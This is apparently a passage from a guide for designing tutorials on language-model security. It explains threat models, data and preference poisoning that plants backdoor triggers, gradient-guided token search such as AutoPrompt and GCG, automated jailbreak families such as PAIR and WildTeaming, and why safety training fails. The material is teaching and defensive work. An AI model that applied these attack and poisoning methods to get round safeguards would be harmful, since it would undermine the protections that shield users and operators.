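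Text has fewer possibilities than images, so the number of possibilities is not a reason to think text is harder. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value may stay the same or move one step up or down, the budget allows up to $3^{150{,}528}$ pictures, or about $10^{71{,}820}$.

The pixel problem is easier despite its size, because one label is correct for all those pictures and the gradient is a useful guide. The $10^{90}$ strings have nothing in common except their length, and the limit of 20 tokens is arbitrary. Many chatbots accept thousands, and each additional token multiplies the number of possible strings by 32,000.

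A bigger problem is that the attacker's input no longer has to stay close to an original. The budget kept a classifier's attacker from simply swapping in a different picture. Rando and colleagues observe that jailbreaks need no such rule, because a harmful reply is a failure whatever the prompt looked like. The library's chatbot should refuse any reader's request for the murderer's name, so giving the name is a failure however long the prompt is.

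Carlini and colleagues admitted that limits on pixel changes do not match real threats, but defended them as a minimum test, because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. The limits also let researchers compare two defences on equal terms. Jailbreak research has given up the budget and has no agreed minimum of this kind. Rando and colleagues say researchers could create one, for instance by limiting attackers to a prefix of fixed length, but that the field has largely preferred to study unlimited attackers. They also set out the opposing view, that researchers have moved on from toy problems to the real one.

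A tutorial can include both kinds of study if the presenter says which is which. A 20-token limit is a fair way to compare two search methods, but the library can learn very little from a test with that limit about whether its chatbot is safe, because readers can use more than 20 tokens.

Some security researchers doubted the focus on small changes well before jailbreaks. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match and have to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. They crop the picture or film a television screen. The changes are obvious, but viewers don't care as long as they can follow the fight. The paper proposes five kinds of limit on the attacker, which also work for language models. Most of the middle column below comes from the paper,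 and the right-hand column gives possible counterparts for language models.

| Limit on the attacker | Older example | Language-model counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The change must be undetectable | The panda | A contract that must look the same as the signed copy |
| The content must survive | A pirated boxing match | A résumé that must keep the applicant's real history |
| The input must not look suspicious | A television advert with a command for a voice assistant | A web page that looks ordinary to human visitors |
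| The input must contain something specific | Malware that must still work | A product review that must still praise the product |
| None | The same voice command, if the attacker doesn't care who hears it | A jailbreak typed into a chat window |

Only the last row describes the typical jailbreak. Prompt injection often belongs in one of the middle rows, because a person may also read the planted text. A presenter who says language-model attackers have no limits is overstating the case.

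### What counts as harm

Without a correct label, someone has to decide in advance which replies are failures. Verma and colleagues suggest starting from the acceptable-use policies that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish, then adding risks specific to the application, such as investment advice from a bank's chatbot. They borrow a distinction between harms most people recognise in any setting, such as leaking private data, and harms people disagree about. Whether a reply is a failure also depends on context, since invented details can help a novelist but ruin a legal brief.

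Many ready-made lists of risks are available, and they differ. *LLM Safety Overview* (2025), a set of slides from the same ACL tutorial as *LLM Security*, shows several under the heading "No standard ones!" One of them, the AIR taxonomy, has 314 risks. The slides give a sensible rule for shortening such lists, which is to separate two risks only when they need different countermeasures. The library can put the murderer's name and the secret twin's identity under one heading, because the same filter would catch both.

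Even a clear list leaves odd cases. Rando and colleagues mention an attacker who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The reply counts as harmful on any list, but the attacker has learned nothing. Verma and colleagues raise the related idea of counting only harm beyond what a web search would provide. This works when the attacker wants information but makes little sense when the goal is a free airline ticket or an abusive message. The test for harm therefore has to follow from the goal in question 1.

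Harm can be hard to define for a chatbot because the same knowledge can take many forms. Rando and colleagues make this point in response to the argument that harm is easier to define than correctness, since a chatbot must only avoid producing certain things, while a classifier must say "guacamole" for guacamole and never for cats. A reader could learn who the murderer is from several replies, none of which names anyone, and it is unclear whether the last reply counts as the failure, or all of them, or none. A presenter can settle such questions by writing two sample replies for the slide, one that barely counts as harmful and one that falls just short.

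### Model, system and request

*LLM Security* describes in its introduction how language models differ from the software that security specialists are used to. Three of the differences change how to write a threat model.

The presenters begin by asking whether the target of an attack is a model or a system. A commercial chatbot is a system made up of a model, filters, hidden instructions and other software. The presenters say that OpenAI responds to some weaknesses in ChatGPT within days by changing the software around the model. A researcher who repeats an attack a week later may therefore be testing a different system under the same name. Downloading a model's weights and running them with standard open-source code is close enough to testing the model alone. A threat model should begin by naming the target and, for a commercial system, the date of the test.

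Confusing the model with the system leads to mistakes in both directions. If the library's model gives away endings but a filter blocks every such reply, the model has failed and the system has not. Someone who tests only the model will overestimate the risk to the library, while someone who tests only the library's website will underestimate the risk to another company that uses the same model without the filter.

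Another difference is that success depends on what the attacker asks for. In ordinary computer security, an attacker who finds a way to run code on a machine can usually run any code. With a language model, the presenters explain, the same attack may fail when the request is for hate speech but work for something else. It may also fail on one try and work on the next. The claim that an attack "breaks the model" is therefore incomplete unless the threat model lists the requests, and a success rate for one list is weak evidence of the rate for another.

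The remaining difference is that a language model does not separate instructions from data, which the presenters call the control plane and the data plane. The standard comparison is with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for something like a surname. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command. A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's question and any web page it has looked up as one sequence of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that current countermeasures try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. It recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning something with authority that an outsider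 can talk into misusing it. The threat model therefore has to list everyone whose text reaches the model, including people who never open the chat window.

### A broad or a narrow definition of security

In traditional computer security, an attack has to damage confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data stay reliable) or availability (the system keeps running). *LLM Security* adopts a much wider definition from ACL's special interest group on security, which covers the "failure modes of LLMs in use" and their causes and remedies. The presenters argue that people expect to be able to trust these models, so security should include making them behave properly.

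A few cases show what each definition lets in.

| Case | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| A medical assistant reveals a patient's record | Yes, confidentiality | Yes |
| A string in a résumé misleads a hiring screener | Yes, integrity | Yes |
| A flood of long requests stops a chatbot from answering | Yes, availability | Yes |
| A jailbroken model gives its user dangerous instructions | No clear fit | Yes |
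| A model invents a capital for Mars, with no attacker | No | Yes |

The narrow definition excludes the fourth case, the main subject of these tutorials, because the dangerous instructions may be no secret, the model's data are intact and the service is running normally. The broad definition includes that case but also the fifth, from Fu and colleagues' slides, in which an imaginary model asked for the capital of Mars answers "Muskland". That answer is a failure, but without an attacker there is no threat model to write. The ACL 2025 presenters seem to have noticed this problem, because *LLM Safety Overview* files invented facts under safety and jailbreaks under security.

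NIST's taxonomy is a better compromise. As Vassilev presents it, the taxonomy keeps three traditional-looking goals (availability, integrity and privacy) and adds misuse for generative models, which means deliberately getting around the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. This covers the fourth case but not the fifth, in which nobody acted deliberately. A tutorial on attacks can adopt these four goals unchanged. A tutorial on guardrails in general has more reason to keep the broad definition, as long as the presenter marks which failures involve an attacker.

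### Attacks during training

An attacker can also act before the model is finished. Xu and He illustrate a backdoor with a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The attacker slips favourable reviews that mention James Bond into the training data and labels them negative. The finished classifier handles other films normally but classifies a favourable remark about a new Bond film as negative. Xu and He measure such an attack with two numbers: the share of inputs containing the trigger that get the attacker's label, and the accuracy on clean inputs, which has to stay high or the owner will notice something is wrong.

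This is *data poisoning*. In *weight poisoning*, the attacker alters a model directly and publishes it for others to download. The backdoor can survive further training on clean data.

Language models add new places for an attacker to interfere, and Chen and colleagues single out two. One is instruction data, the sample requests and replies that teach a model to follow instructions. The other is preference data, the human rankings used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. For example, someone ranking replies for the library could always prefer the reply that names the murderer, but only when the question mentions an umbrella. If enough such rankings get through, the model may learn to reveal the ending to anyone who asks for it and mentions an umbrella.

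Verma and colleagues think that training-time attacks are more likely to come from insiders or intelligence agencies because of the access these attacks require. Chen (2024) gives a reason to doubt this in *Combating Security and Privacy Issues in the Era of LLMs*, the opening slides of the NAACL tutorial, citing research in which $60 was enough to poison under 0.01% of a huge web dataset and plant a backdoor that worked more than 60% of the time. The two views are compatible if the threat model specifies which data the attacker can reach, since anyone can put text on the web but few people can alter a company's preference rankings.

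Poisoning attacks also have a kind of budget. Xu and He describe an experiment on a translation system in which 32 of 200,000 examples were poisoned, and they call this 0.016% share a "poison budget". Success also depends on the attacker's aim, as with jailbreaks. In another experiment on their slides, attackers planted text to make a translation system add an insulting or false word. They got "madman Van Gogh" for "Van Gogh" 91.8% of the time, but "flat earth" for "earth" only 2.6% of the time. The standard score for translation quality rose slightly in both cases, so a routine check would not have revealed either attack.

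*LLM Security* has a single bullet on data poisoning, which explains that jailbreaks typically come later. If a tutorial leaves out poisoning entirely, its audience will probably assume that a model is trustworthy until someone sends it a bad prompt, and that enough testing will reveal its faults. Neither assumption is safe for a model downloaded from a stranger. If the trigger for a poisoned model's bad behaviour is one particular ordered pair of tokens, a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about a billion such pairs, and a tester has no reason to try the right one. The audience also won't learn about defences such as cleaning the training data, which do nothing against ordinary jailbreaks.

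Presenters could still reasonably leave the details out of a three-hour session on jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues point out that a rigorous test of a backdoor traditionally means training the model from scratch, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Demonstrations therefore tend to use small models, and it's unclear how much they show about large ones. But presenters should at least take about five seconds to answer question 4 aloud: "we assume that nobody has tampered with the training data or the weights".

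### A threat model for a shop's chatbot

Suppose an online bicycle shop has a chatbot that answers questions about orders and can issue refund vouchers. The shop's rules allow vouchers only for orders from the last 30 days. A complete threat model for this chatbot fits on one slide.

| Line | Content |
|---|---|
| Under attack | The whole system as it ran on 1 March: the model, its instructions, the filter on its replies and its link to the voucher database |
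| Goal | A customer wants a voucher for an order that is too old |
| Knowledge | The refund rules and how the filter works, but not the daily code that staff use to approve exceptions, which the chatbot never receives |
| Access | Black-box: the ordinary chat window |
| Stage | After release; nobody has tampered with the training data or the weights |
| Limits | One account, one day, 50 messages, any text but no images |
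| Harm | The database records a voucher for an order more than 30 days old |
| Out of scope | Rude replies, other customers' data, and instructions planted in documents |

Anyone can disagree with these choices. For example, a shop with determined fraudsters might think 50 messages is far too few. Because the slide gives a specific number, a tester can run the attack again with 500.

If the line on harm is changed to "The chatbot behaves inappropriately" and the line on scope is removed, the same test can produce three different success rates. Suppose the shop hires a tester, who holds 100 conversations with the chatbot. In 12 of them the chatbot politely issues a voucher against the rules, and in another 5 it is rude to the customer but issues no voucher. The finance department counts only the vouchers and reports a success rate of 12%. The marketing department, which worries about screenshots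 of rude replies, counts only those and reports 5%. The tester counts both and reports 17%.

The chatbot's supplier then adds a filter for rude language and repeats the test. The rude replies disappear, but the 12 vouchers remain. Marketing considers the problem solved, finance sees no improvement, and the supplier advertises a defence that stopped every inappropriate reply. They have all read the transcripts correctly, and further testing won't show who is right. Under the original line, the rate was 12% both before and after the filter, so the supplier would have had no improvement to advertise.

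## Teaching how attacks are found

After explaining the threat model, a presenter can show how an attacker searches for a prompt that works. The plan above gives 20 minutes to one white-box method, and the obvious choice is *gradient-guided token search*, which uses a model's gradient to suggest tokens to try. GCG, the influential attack from 2023, works this way. In *LLM Security*, the presenters name AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, as GCG's precursor. AutoPrompt searches for prompts that help a model classify film reviews or recall facts, so a presenter can show every step with real examples without displaying a jailbreak.

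### What AutoPrompt looks for

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) studied what language models have already learned before being trained for a particular task. They used models that fill in blanks. If a model reads a film review followed by a blank, the word it chooses can show whether it classifies the review as favourable. The words between the review and the blank matter a lot, and people are not very good at guessing which ones work best. With "this movie was" before the blank, RoBERTa classified 85.2% of the reviews correctly, and BERT, an older model, 63.2%. With the words AutoPrompt found, RoBERTa's accuracy rose to 91.4% and BERT's to 82.3%.

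An AutoPrompt prompt consists of the review, a few *trigger tokens* and the blank. The same trigger tokens follow every review. Several words can count as the same answer ("marvelous" as positive, "worse" as negative), so the probability of a label is a sum:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}}) = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{V}_y} p(\text{blank} = w \mid x_{\text{prompt}})$$

Here $y$ is the label, $x_{\text{prompt}}$ is the whole prompt, and $\mathcal{V}_y$ is the set of words that count as $y$. The goal is to find trigger tokens that maximize the probability of the correct label across a batch of reviews.

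The simplest search would take one trigger position, try every token there and keep the best. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that means running the model 32,000 times on the batch to settle a single position. The gradient offers a shortcut. A token enters the model as an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and the gradient gives the slope for each number: how fast the logarithm of the probability rises as that number rises. Let $e$ be the embedding of the current token and $e'$ that of a possible replacement. The estimated effect of the swap is

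$$(e' - e)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e} \log p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}})$$

Multiplying the change in each number by that number's slope and adding up the results gives the estimate. This is the same arithmetic as in the three-input panda classifier, where the weights were the slopes. Mathematicians call the estimate *first-order* because it assumes that the slopes stay the same all the way from one token to the other.

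The attacker can estimate the effect of every token in the vocabulary from just two passes through the model. A *forward pass* runs the model on the prompt, and a *backward pass* works back through it to get the gradient. The estimates are inexact because the slopes change between tokens, so AutoPrompt uses them only to list promising candidates. It then runs the model on each candidate and keeps the one that gives the highest probability. With ten candidates, that takes ten more forward passes instead of 32,000.

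As a procedure:

1. Fill the trigger positions with placeholders.
2. Pick a position and compute the gradient for its embedding over a batch of reviews.
3. Estimate the effect of every possible replacement and list the $k$ best.
4. Run the model with each of the $k$ candidates in place, on a fresh batch.
5. Keep the best one and move on to another position.

Before Shin and colleagues used the estimate, *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) had used it to find single letters that, when replaced, would make a classifier mislabel a news story's topic. Changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a story about the centenary of Soweto from world news to science and technology. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) then adapted the estimate in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* to find strings that work on any input, and two of them later worked on AutoPrompt.

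### A case where the estimate is wrong

A small example with invented numbers shows why presenters shouldn't skip the re-check, which they are tempted to do because the formula looks like the clever part.

A model reads "I finished it in one night", then one trigger token, then a blank. The goal is to make it fill the blank with "good". The trigger can be one of four tokens, each with an embedding of two numbers. It is currently "the", which gives "good" a probability of 0.20, and the gradient at that point is $(0.4,\ 0.3)$.

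| Token | Embedding | Estimated change in log-probability | Probability when the model runs | Actual change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the (current) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| lamp | (4, 1) | +1.2 | 0.05 | −1.39 |
| so | (2, 2) | +0.7 | 0.45 | +0.81 |
| book | (0, 2) | −0.1 | 0.15 | −0.29 |

For "lamp", the first number rises by 3 and the second doesn't change, so the estimate is $3 \times 0.4 + 0 \times 0.3 = 1.2$, the highest. For "so", both numbers rise by 1, which gives $0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7$. The search shortlists two candidates, so it re-checks "lamp" and "so" and drops "book". The model then runs once with each. The search keeps "so" because it raises the probability to 0.45, while "lamp" cuts it to 0.05.

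The estimate was wrong for "lamp" because the slopes describe what happens very close to "the", and they are unreliable three units away, where "lamp" is. If the list had held only one candidate, it would have been "lamp", and the search would have made the prompt worse or, if it had a rule against that, left the prompt unchanged. Wallace and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real attack on a sentiment classifier, where re-checking more candidates greatly improved the results.

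### What carries over from projected gradient descent

An audience that has just seen projected gradient descent (PGD) applied to the panda image already knows half of this method. The two procedures correspond as follows.

| Step | PGD on an image | Gradient-guided token search |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A random point within the budget | Placeholder or filler tokens |
| Measure | The slope for every pixel value | The slope for every number in a token's embedding |
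| Move | All pixels at once, by a small amount | Usually one token, all the way to another token |
| Stay within the rules | Projection back into the budget | No projection, because every candidate is a real token |
| Check | New slopes after each small step | A forward pass for every candidate on the list |
| Repeat | Until the loss stops rising | Until no swap helps, or the time runs out |

Both methods use gradients at the current input to choose the next step, so both need white-box access to some model. When Wallace and colleagues restarted their search, it finished with a similar loss each time, as Mądry and colleagues' search had. Wallace and colleagues took this to mean that several effective triggers exist.

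A token search cannot take small steps, because there is nothing between "the" and "so" to stop at. The re-check has to account for the changing slopes instead.

Wallace and colleagues also tried a method closer to PGD, in which they moved a token's embedding a short way along the gradient and then switched to the nearest real token. They dropped it because it took longer to converge than the first-order estimate. The toy case shows one way this method can stall. A step of 0.5 times the gradient moves the embedding from $(1,\ 1)$ to $(1.2,\ 1.15)$, where the nearest token is still "the", so the search returns to its starting point and repeating the step gives the same result.

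Changing everything at once is also harder with tokens, because the best choice for one position depends on its neighbours. Ebrahimi and colleagues handled this with *beam search*, which keeps several of the best partly changed texts at each step instead of one. For $r$ changes and a beam of $b$ texts, it needs on the order of $b \times r$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every possible letter at every position would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. Wallace and colleagues found that beam search did little for attacks on classifiers but helped a lot against reading-comprehension systems.

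The biggest difference is that token search against language models has no budget limiting how much the input may change. When Ebrahimi and colleagues moved from swapping letters to swapping whole words, they still required each replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, so that the review would keep its meaning. Under those rules, one or two swaps fooled the classifier on just 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Neither AutoPrompt nor a jailbreak has such rules. Much of the power of token search against language models comes from this freedom, and a presenter who compares its results with those for the panda should mention the difference.

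### From the precursor to the attack

GCG keeps this search and changes the objective. Robey derives the new objective in a few slides. Ideally, the attacker would maximise the probability that a judge calls the reply objectionable. But a verdict on a finished reply is a yes or a no, with no slope to follow. GCG therefore substitutes something the model can compute: the probability that the reply begins with a string the attacker has chosen. If the string is $T_1, \dots, T_m$, the request is $G$ and the added tokens are $S$, the search looks for

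$$\max_{S} \; \prod_{i=1}^{m} p\left(T_i \mid G, S, T_1, \dots, T_{i-1}\right)$$

This is AutoPrompt's problem again with a whole opening in place of a single blank.

The library's chatbot can show how the substitute objective fails. Suppose the chosen opening is "The murderer is". The reply "The murderer is a secret I must keep" satisfies the objective without giving anything away. "It was the gardener" spoils the book but scores badly because it begins with different words. The search optimises only the opening, so someone still has to read the rest of the reply to check whether the attack worked.

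AutoPrompt also teaches caution about interpreting failed searches. Shin and colleagues describe prompting as giving a lower bound on what a model knows. On two datasets about paraphrase and entailment, neither the prompts they wrote themselves nor AutoPrompt's did much better than chance, but they declined to conclude that BERT knew nothing about either subject. A better search might have found better words. The same caution applies when a token search fails to jailbreak a model, especially since they admit their search is greedy (it takes the best-looking swap each time and never looks further ahead) and sometimes brittle.

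The triggers are usually nonsense. The best one for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which nobody would have thought of. This is a drawback for an attacker because, as *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes, simple rules can detect such strings. The paper sets out to generate natural-sounding triggers instead, again for sentiment analysis.

*LLM Security* sums up GCG as very effective but slow, unreadable and limited to white-box models. The last point is a little too strong. The search needs the gradients of some model, but the attacker may use the result on another. Wallace and colleagues searched for single words that would mislead models trained to say whether one sentence follows from another. Adding "championship" to the second sentence cut one model's accuracy on pairs where it did follow from 89.46% to 0.06%. On a model whose gradients the search had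 never used, accuracy fell from 90.88% to 0.77%. (An attendee may reasonably object that a sentence with a championship in it no longer follows from the first.)

Triggers don't transfer reliably between models, however. In the same paper, a trigger for "who" questions produced the planned answer 48.3% of the time on the reading-comprehension model it was made for, but only 4.2% on another. A trigger for "why" questions worked more often on the second model (49.7%) than on the first (31.6%). An attacker with only black-box access can try a trigger made for another model but can't rely on it to work.

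### Five families of search

The tutorials cover many named attacks, most of which belong to five families. For each family, an attendee needs to know what the search changes, what the target returns, and how the search uses that to choose the next attempt.

| Family | What the search changes | Access | Main cost | Readability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Single tokens | Weights and gradients of some model | Many passes through a model the attacker has to run | Usually nonsense | Slow, and filters can spot the text |
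| Genetic search | A population of whole prompts | Replies or probabilities, depending on the score | One run for every prompt in every generation | Usually readable | Mostly recombines what it started with |
| Rewriting by another language model | One prompt, revised after each reply | Replies | Calls to the target, the rewriter and a judge | Readable | Only as good as the rewriter and the judge |
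| Strategies mined from real users | Combinations of known tactics | Replies | A large job once, then little per prompt | Readable | Finds little that users have never tried |
| Multi-turn conversation | A plan and the next message | Replies within one conversation | Several model calls for every turn | Readable | Hard to repeat exactly |

*Genetic search*, modeled on breeding, starts with a set of prompts, scores each one, discards the worst, and makes new prompts by combining or slightly changing the rest. It needs no gradient. If the score is the probability of a wanted reply, the attacker has to see the model's probabilities, but if a judge scores the replies, an ordinary chat window is enough. The number of runs is easy to overlook. A population of 50 prompts over 20 generations takes 1,000 runs of the target model. If none of the first 50 prompts contains a useful idea and the changes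 are small, later generations may not contain one either.

*Rewriting by another language model* is the best candidate for the black-box method that the plan teaches in 15 minutes. A rewriter model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. The rewriter then receives the earlier attempts and their scores and writes a revised prompt. The best-known example is PAIR, whose paper has "in Twenty Queries" in its title. Twenty queries is very few compared with token search.

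A harmless goal is enough to demonstrate the whole loop. Suppose the rewriter has to get the target to describe the moon in exactly seven words, and the judge counts them. The target first answers with twelve words, then nine, then seven. If the judge had returned only "no" after the first two attempts, the rewriter would have had no indication whether to ask for a longer or shorter answer. This is why these attacks usually depend on a graded score, and an inaccurate judge can misdirect the search. Attendees can also see that the method uses no gradients and that every attempt is in plain English.

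The *strategies mined from real users* come from chat logs. *LLM Security* gives most space to WildTeaming, which draws on two collections of about a million conversations each. People labelled some of the tactics by hand and GPT-4 found more, producing 5,700 clusters. Another model then combines several tactics with a plain harmful request, and the system discards results that are off topic or no longer harmful. According to the slides, WildTeaming found a more varied set of successful attacks than PAIR over 30 attempts. This makes sense because a rewriter that starts from one prompt tends to stay near it, while WildTeaming can draw on tactics from thousands of people.

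*Multi-turn* attacks are spread over a conversation. In X-Teaming, another system on the slides, one model plans the attack, a second writes each message, a third scores each reply out of five, and a fourth revises a message when the score drops. A five-turn conversation takes at least 16 model calls, one for the plan and five each for the writer, the target and the scorer. The presenters don't report how much compute multi-turn attacks or genetic search need, so anyone who borrows the slides should add those figures. Multi-turn attacks are also hard to reproduce, because a slight difference in the target's second reply leads to a different third message from the attacker.

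The families overlap. A genetic search can use a language model to make its changes, and a multi-turn attack can begin with mined tactics. Presenters don't need to classify these hybrids, as long as they can explain what each one changes and what feedback it gets.

### Sorting attacks by input or by mechanism

Fu and colleagues organised their 2024 tutorial by the type of input and system, starting with text alone, then text with images, then more complex systems such as several models working together. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023), the survey on which the tutorial was based, classifies attacks more finely, with separate columns for the kind of model, where the malicious input enters, the attacker's access, the type of attack and the goal.

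The survey's table helps with the old dispute about jailbreaks and prompt injection by putting an attack's type and its goal in separate columns. Prompt injection is a type and breaking a model's safety training is a goal, so a single attack can involve both. The survey's chapters are less consistent, treating "Jailbreak Attacks" and "Prompt Injection" as two kinds of the same thing.

*LLM Security* sorts automatic jailbreaks by mechanism. *Optimisation* covers gradient search, genetic search and rewriting. *Side-channel communication* covers requests in a form other than plain language, such as code or a picture. *Distribution-based* attacks imitate prompts that people have written or examples that the model has seen. The tutorial also distinguishes token-level from prompt-level attacks, single-turn from multi-turn, and manual from automatic.

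Sorting attacks by input makes them easy to classify, since a prompt either contains a picture or doesn't. It also gives testers a checklist. If the library's chatbot accepts photographs of book covers, a tester who has sent only text can see from the scheme that images still need testing. But sorting by input separates methods that work the same way. An attacker can use gradients to alter pixels or to choose tokens, and the 2024 scheme puts these in different blocks, so the audience may not notice that the underlying idea is the same.

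A scheme based on mechanism puts those two together and gives attendees a better chance of understanding a new paper. Its weakness is that the three headings in *LLM Security* classify attacks by different criteria. Optimisation refers to how the attacker finds a prompt, side-channel communication to what form the request takes, and distribution-based to where the ideas come from. An attack that uses gradients to alter a picture fits under both of the first two headings, and multi-turn attacks appear on the slides after all three.

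Mechanism is the better way to organize the five-minute map in the plan, because the next 35 minutes explain two mechanisms. The same slide can also show the type of input, in a grid with the five families as rows and text, images and connected tools as columns. Attendees can then see the empty cells as well as the filled ones, and the presenter can point to the two cells that the session will cover in depth.

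### Red-teaming by people and by programs

Red-teaming comes from military exercises and computer security, where a red team plays an opponent. The slides of *LLM Security* define red-teaming a language model more loosely, as probing it for vulnerabilities, biases and weaknesses. This is useful, but it is hard to know when to stop without an opponent in mind. The bicycle shop's threat model sets a stopping point in advance, because it specifies the opponent and limits the number of messages.

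The slides compare human and automatic red-teaming on cost and variety. People are good at thinking of new attacks, but hiring and training them is expensive. Programs are cheap to run at scale but are poor at exploring different kinds of attack. In *Test-time Threats to LLMs*, part of the 2024 NAACL tutorial, Xiao likewise criticizes hand-crafted attacks as hard to scale.

Suppose two people spend an afternoon testing the library's chatbot and send 120 prompts based on 30 ideas, or four prompts per idea. A program then sends 10,000 prompts based on four ideas, or 2,500 per idea. Suppose also that one of the program's ideas works once in 500 tries on average, with each try independent. The program has a chance of $1 - 0.998^{2500}$, or about 99.3%, of exposing the fault. If the people had also thought of that idea, their four prompts would have had a chance of $1 - 0.998^4$, or about 0.8%.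 But if another idea works every time and only the people have thought of it, they will find that fault the first time they try the idea. The program would miss it even after a million more prompts based on its four ideas.

The number of prompts is a poor measure of coverage. A tester should report the number of distinct attack ideas, the number of tries for each, and the cost. The evaluation toolkit in *SoK* (2025) logs costs alongside safety scores, so testers can compare the two.

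*LLM Security* links to two studies from 2022, one in which people attacked models by hand and one in which a language model generated the tests. Both came out before ChatGPT, so they are good for explaining the difference between the two approaches, but neither is a guide to current practice.

By 2025 manual and automated methods had largely merged. WildTeaming takes its ideas from people and leaves the combining to a model, while X-Teaming gives several models the roles people would have in a team. Known attacks had also become plentiful. *SoK* came with a collection of 445,752 jailbreak entries from 14 sources, each labelled with source and tactic. Running such a collection against a new model is an easy way to check for old faults, but it won't find new kinds of fault. The presenters of *LLM Security* similarly distinguish benchmarking, which should give the same result each time, from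 discovery, where one success is enough. They add that individuals tend to find new attacks first and share them in small communities, and that papers often miss what those people know.

In 2025, Rando and colleagues still rated human red-teaming above automated attacks, and in February 2026 Brau and Mura had their audience attack the airline's chatbot by hand. Attacking by hand is also more practical for a tutorial, since attendees can do it on a laptop in ten minutes. A sensible use of current automation is to have a program try people's ideas many times. In the library example, the program would try all 30 human ideas as well as its own four. Even if none overlapped, 10,000 prompts would allow 294 tries for each.

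### Names without mechanisms, and slides that work as instructions

The most common fault in this part of a tutorial is listing methods without explaining how they work. *LLM Security* explains GCG's starting point, loop and drawbacks, but gives genetic search only three paper titles and one line about mutation and selection. That doesn't tell the audience what the score is, what computes it or how much computation each generation takes. A presenter can test a slide by covering up the method names. If the remaining text doesn't explain how one attempt leads to the next, the names belong in the reading list.

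An explanation of an attack can also sound complete while missing a step. "It uses gradients to pick the best token" leaves out the step that re-checks the candidates, and an attendee who believes it will not understand why the attack is slow or why a longer candidate list helps. The four-token table takes about five minutes and prevents this misunderstanding.

The opposite fault is too much detail of the wrong kind. Fu and colleagues print an attack string on an early slide, Robey reproduces a complete jailbreak template, and *LLM Security* has one slide filled with full-length attack prompts and another that ranks tactics by frequency. These slides show vividly what attacks look like in practice, but they explain very little about the search that produced them, and an attendee can copy the attacks without understanding anything. Even examples from older research need to be chosen carefully.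 Some of Wallace and colleagues' examples make a model produce racist text, while the "championship" example illustrates triggers just as well without offending anyone.

AutoPrompt is also dual-use, since a capable attendee could change the objective and have an attack, and a presenter shouldn't claim otherwise. But that person would still need a model with available weights, computing time and a fair amount of skill, and GCG has been public since 2023. The audience also can't judge a defence against gradient search without knowing how the search works. A finished prompt has a much worse balance of risk and benefit, because it requires no skill to use and teaches almost nothing. If the audience needs to see an optimised string, a presenter can show the five odd words AutoPrompt found for classifying film reviews with RoBERTa.

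## Teaching why safety training fails and what defends against attack

The plan gives ten minutes to the causes of jailbreaks before turning to defences, because a defence is easier to judge once the audience knows which weakness it addresses. The 2024 ACL tutorial used the same order. Its slides, *Causes of Vulnerabilities in LLM*, trace the failures to pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of text), fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), and limits on what any filter can detect. Tutorials on image classifiers attributed failures to patterns in the data that help predict a label but mean nothing to a person.

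### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Two of the causes on those slides come from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). The paper is still standard teaching material, and *Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Tandon, 2025) is a university lecture built around it.

*Competing objectives* arise because a chatbot learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Suppose a reader asks the library's chatbot for a complete chapter-by-chapter summary of a detective novel. A complete summary would give away the ending, so the chatbot can't both follow the instruction and keep the ending secret. An attacker looks for requests where refusing would make the model do as badly as possible on its other goals.

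Wei and colleagues tested this with paired prompts. They took 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming and added an instruction about how to word the reply, chosen so that a refusal would fit badly. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 7 of the requests with this instruction and 2 with a control instruction that a refusal would fit. A second pair of instructions produced 8 and 0 harmful answers. Both versions added text to the request, so the added text alone doesn't explain the difference. The numbers are small, though, and the first pair made no difference on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which gave no harmful answers with either instruction.

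*Mismatched generalisation* means that a model can understand a request in a form that safety training never covered. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to answer requests that it hasn't learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues rewrote the 32 requests in a computer encoding that people can't read at sight. GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 11 of them, and the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo to only one. Another 29 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't decode the requests.

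The comparison is suggestive but not controlled, since the two models also differ in their training. Wei and colleagues say they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because the companies keep the details of their models private. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says the reasons for failure are still not understood well enough, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still tests mismatched generalisation as a hypothesis.

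The two causes call for different remedies. More data and bigger models won't help when objectives compete, because the trade-off is part of what training optimises. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers may have to build in human values from pretraining onwards. For mismatched generalisation, they propose *safety-capability parity*, meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A less capable filter can't block requests written in an encoding that only the model can decode.

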